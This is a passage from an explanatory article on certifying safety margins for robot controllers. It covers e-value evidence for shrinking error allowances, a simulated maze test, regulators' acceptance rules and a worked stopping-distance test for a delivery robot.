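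Watching for small margins falls far short of guaranteeing safety. Of the losses, 53% happened at moments with larger margins, and even when the margin is small, a supervisor may react too late. The quick signal also comes from the controller's own network, which can be wrong about which situations matter. In the game Pong, it seemed to underestimate the importance of some. Random actions are also less harmful than the worst ones because some happen to be right, so a controller that tolerates eight random actions might lose after two chosen by an attacker.

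### Letting evidence reduce the allowance

People set the timetable for the robot's staged plan. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) let a controller make such changes itself as it collects data. The controller uses an imperfect model to predict a safety score for the system's next position, then subtracts an allowance for the model's errors before checking whether a command is acceptable.

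Trakas and colleagues call this allowance a "robustness margin". It is a required margin, because its size depends on how wrong the model might be. It is measured in units of the safety score, so it does not measure how far conditions can move before the system becomes unsafe.

The controller works in four steps:

1. It starts with a cautious allowance that its designers know to be large enough.
2. After every move, it compares the actual safety score with the prediction and records any shortfall.
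3. For each smaller candidate allowance, it keeps a running total of the evidence that shortfalls rarely exceed that candidate.
4. Once the evidence for a candidate reaches a threshold, the controller may use it. It picks the smallest such candidate whose evidence still applies to the present situation, and returns to the cautious allowance if there is none.

A worked example shows how the evidence grows. Suppose a robot sometimes ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted, and the designers want to rule out that this happens at least 10% of the time. The evidence starts at 1. Each clean observation multiplies it by 1.05, and each observation in which the robot ends up too close multiplies it by 0.55. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

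0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the evidence has no tendency to grow, and at higher rates it tends to shrink. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6, a run of 62 clean observations is enough to pass that threshold. If the robot ends up too close once along the way, it needs 74 clean observations instead.

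The 5% limit holds however often the controller checks, unlike the limit in a test with a fixed number of runs. But the fixed test needs less data, ruling out a 10% rate with 95% confidence after 29 clean observations. The evidence could also reach 20 after 29 clean observations if each one multiplied it by 1.11, but then a single bad observation would reduce it to zero permanently. Trakas and colleagues run several sets of multipliers side by side and average the results, so they don't have to choose just one.

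The test used a simulated robot in a maze of walls and cones, with 200 runs per setting. The risk of the shortfall exceeding the allowance was supposed to stay at or below 30% at every step. The table shows one group of settings. Quantile tracking, an existing method, controls only how often shortfalls exceed the allowance on average over time.

| Method | Average allowance, as a share of the cautious one | Average trip time | Steps that broke the safety condition | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% at least once |
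|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious allowance | 100% | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence, with a crude limit on how fast risk can rise | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Evidence, with a tighter limit | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| No allowance | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% | not reported |

With the tighter limit, the evidence method was almost as fast as quantile tracking and never exceeded the permitted risk in 200 runs, which puts the true share of runs that would exceed it below about 1.5%. But the robot saved only about three seconds per trip, and it broke the safety condition on 7.4% of steps instead of none. Breaking the condition means that the safety score fell too fast, not necessarily that the robot collided with something.

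A 30% risk per step is also far too high for any guarantee about a whole trip. Trakas and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that the robot ever leaves its safe region. With the settings in the table, that limit reaches 100% only five steps after the controller could first adopt a smaller allowance. To rule out a risk as small as 0.1% per step, the controller would need about 3,000 clean observations, even with the fastest-growing multiplier.

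The guarantee rests on two assumptions. Designers must know an allowance that always covers the model's error and leaves the robot some acceptable command. They must also know a limit on how fast the risk can rise as the robot's position, commands and surroundings change, because the evidence is about the past. When Trakas and colleagues applied their test to simulated stock prices, it approved one candidate on day 725, but the risk then rose above the permitted level again. In the maze, they knew the largest possible disturbance and how quickly disturbances could change. A manufacturer that has to guess these numbers can still use the method, but loses the guarantee if the guess is too optimistic.

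### Acceptance rules fixed before testing

A manufacturer that chooses r after seeing m can always get a ratio above 1 by accepting a higher risk, dropping an awkward quantity or assuming a narrower range of floors. Acceptance rules prevent this only if they are set before the tests.

AESIA's official guide, which is not legally binding, tells developers to set their robustness requirements and measures first, then plan the experiments, run them, analyse and interpret the results, and decide. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to set a boundary for each expected disturbance, such as how much of a pedestrian another object may hide. Developers should then set a target performance range within that boundary and justify their choice. They should also test with disturbances not used in training, since a network trained on images rotated by 90 degrees may still fail on images rotated by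 45.

Under AESIA's procedure, if a system is not robust enough, developers may change the measures, the experiments or the way they collect data, and they try again until they reach the goal. Some repetition is unavoidable, but each attempt gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time, the system has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Developers can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and making each test stricter, as they would when testing several points in a bisection. They should also keep a record of every attempt, as the provider in one of AESIA's examples does.

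Levy and Perl go further and separate the people who set the limit from the people who run the test. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances the certificate must cover. The developer then samples disturbances in that range and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, using the RoMA method described earlier and an extension of it. The system passes only if this bound does not exceed the authority's limit. Any material update to the system, or change in where it operates, requires a new certificate.

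Separating the two roles is the strongest part of the proposal, but the statistics are much less convincing for very low failure rates. Levy and Perl use the example of a car's emergency braking camera with a limit of one failure per billion hours, which they divide among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. They report no measurements. Their sample-size inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion samples to estimate a failure rate to within one in a billion with 99% confidence. Even a test that allows no failures would need 4.6 billion samples. They cite a comparison in which RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on small networks, but an error a hundredth of that size would still be far larger than a limit of one in a billion. For a limit of one in a thousand, the same inequality requires about 2.3 million samples, which is feasible in a simulator.

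The proposal also allows developers to narrow the range of disturbances if the network's scores don't fit a bell curve, provided that they flag the parts left uncertified. This lets developers change a range that the authority was supposed to have settled. A better rule, set in advance, would deny those parts a certificate and prohibit the system from operating in them.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to run the delivery robot at 2.5 m/s and retest it every month. Friction may fall from 0.60 to 0.58 before the next test, so the robot needs a margin of 3.72 measured from 0.58. If slippery floors and slow sensors never shorten the stopping distance, four successful stops are enough to prove that the robot has this margin.

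| Friction of the test floor | Sensor delay | Required result | Predicted stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.282 | 0.252 s | within 1.8 m | 1.76 m |
| 0.301 | 0.280 s | within 1.8 m | 1.76 m |
| 0.329 | 0.310 s | within 1.8 m | 1.74 m |
| 0.379 | 0.349 s | within 1.8 m | 1.71 m |

The manufacturer should write down the table before the first test, along with the state of the brakes, the load and the slope of the floor. If the robot overshoots on any of the four stops, it may not run at 2.5 m/s. If it passes all four, the approval lasts one month but ends early if anyone measures friction below 0.58.
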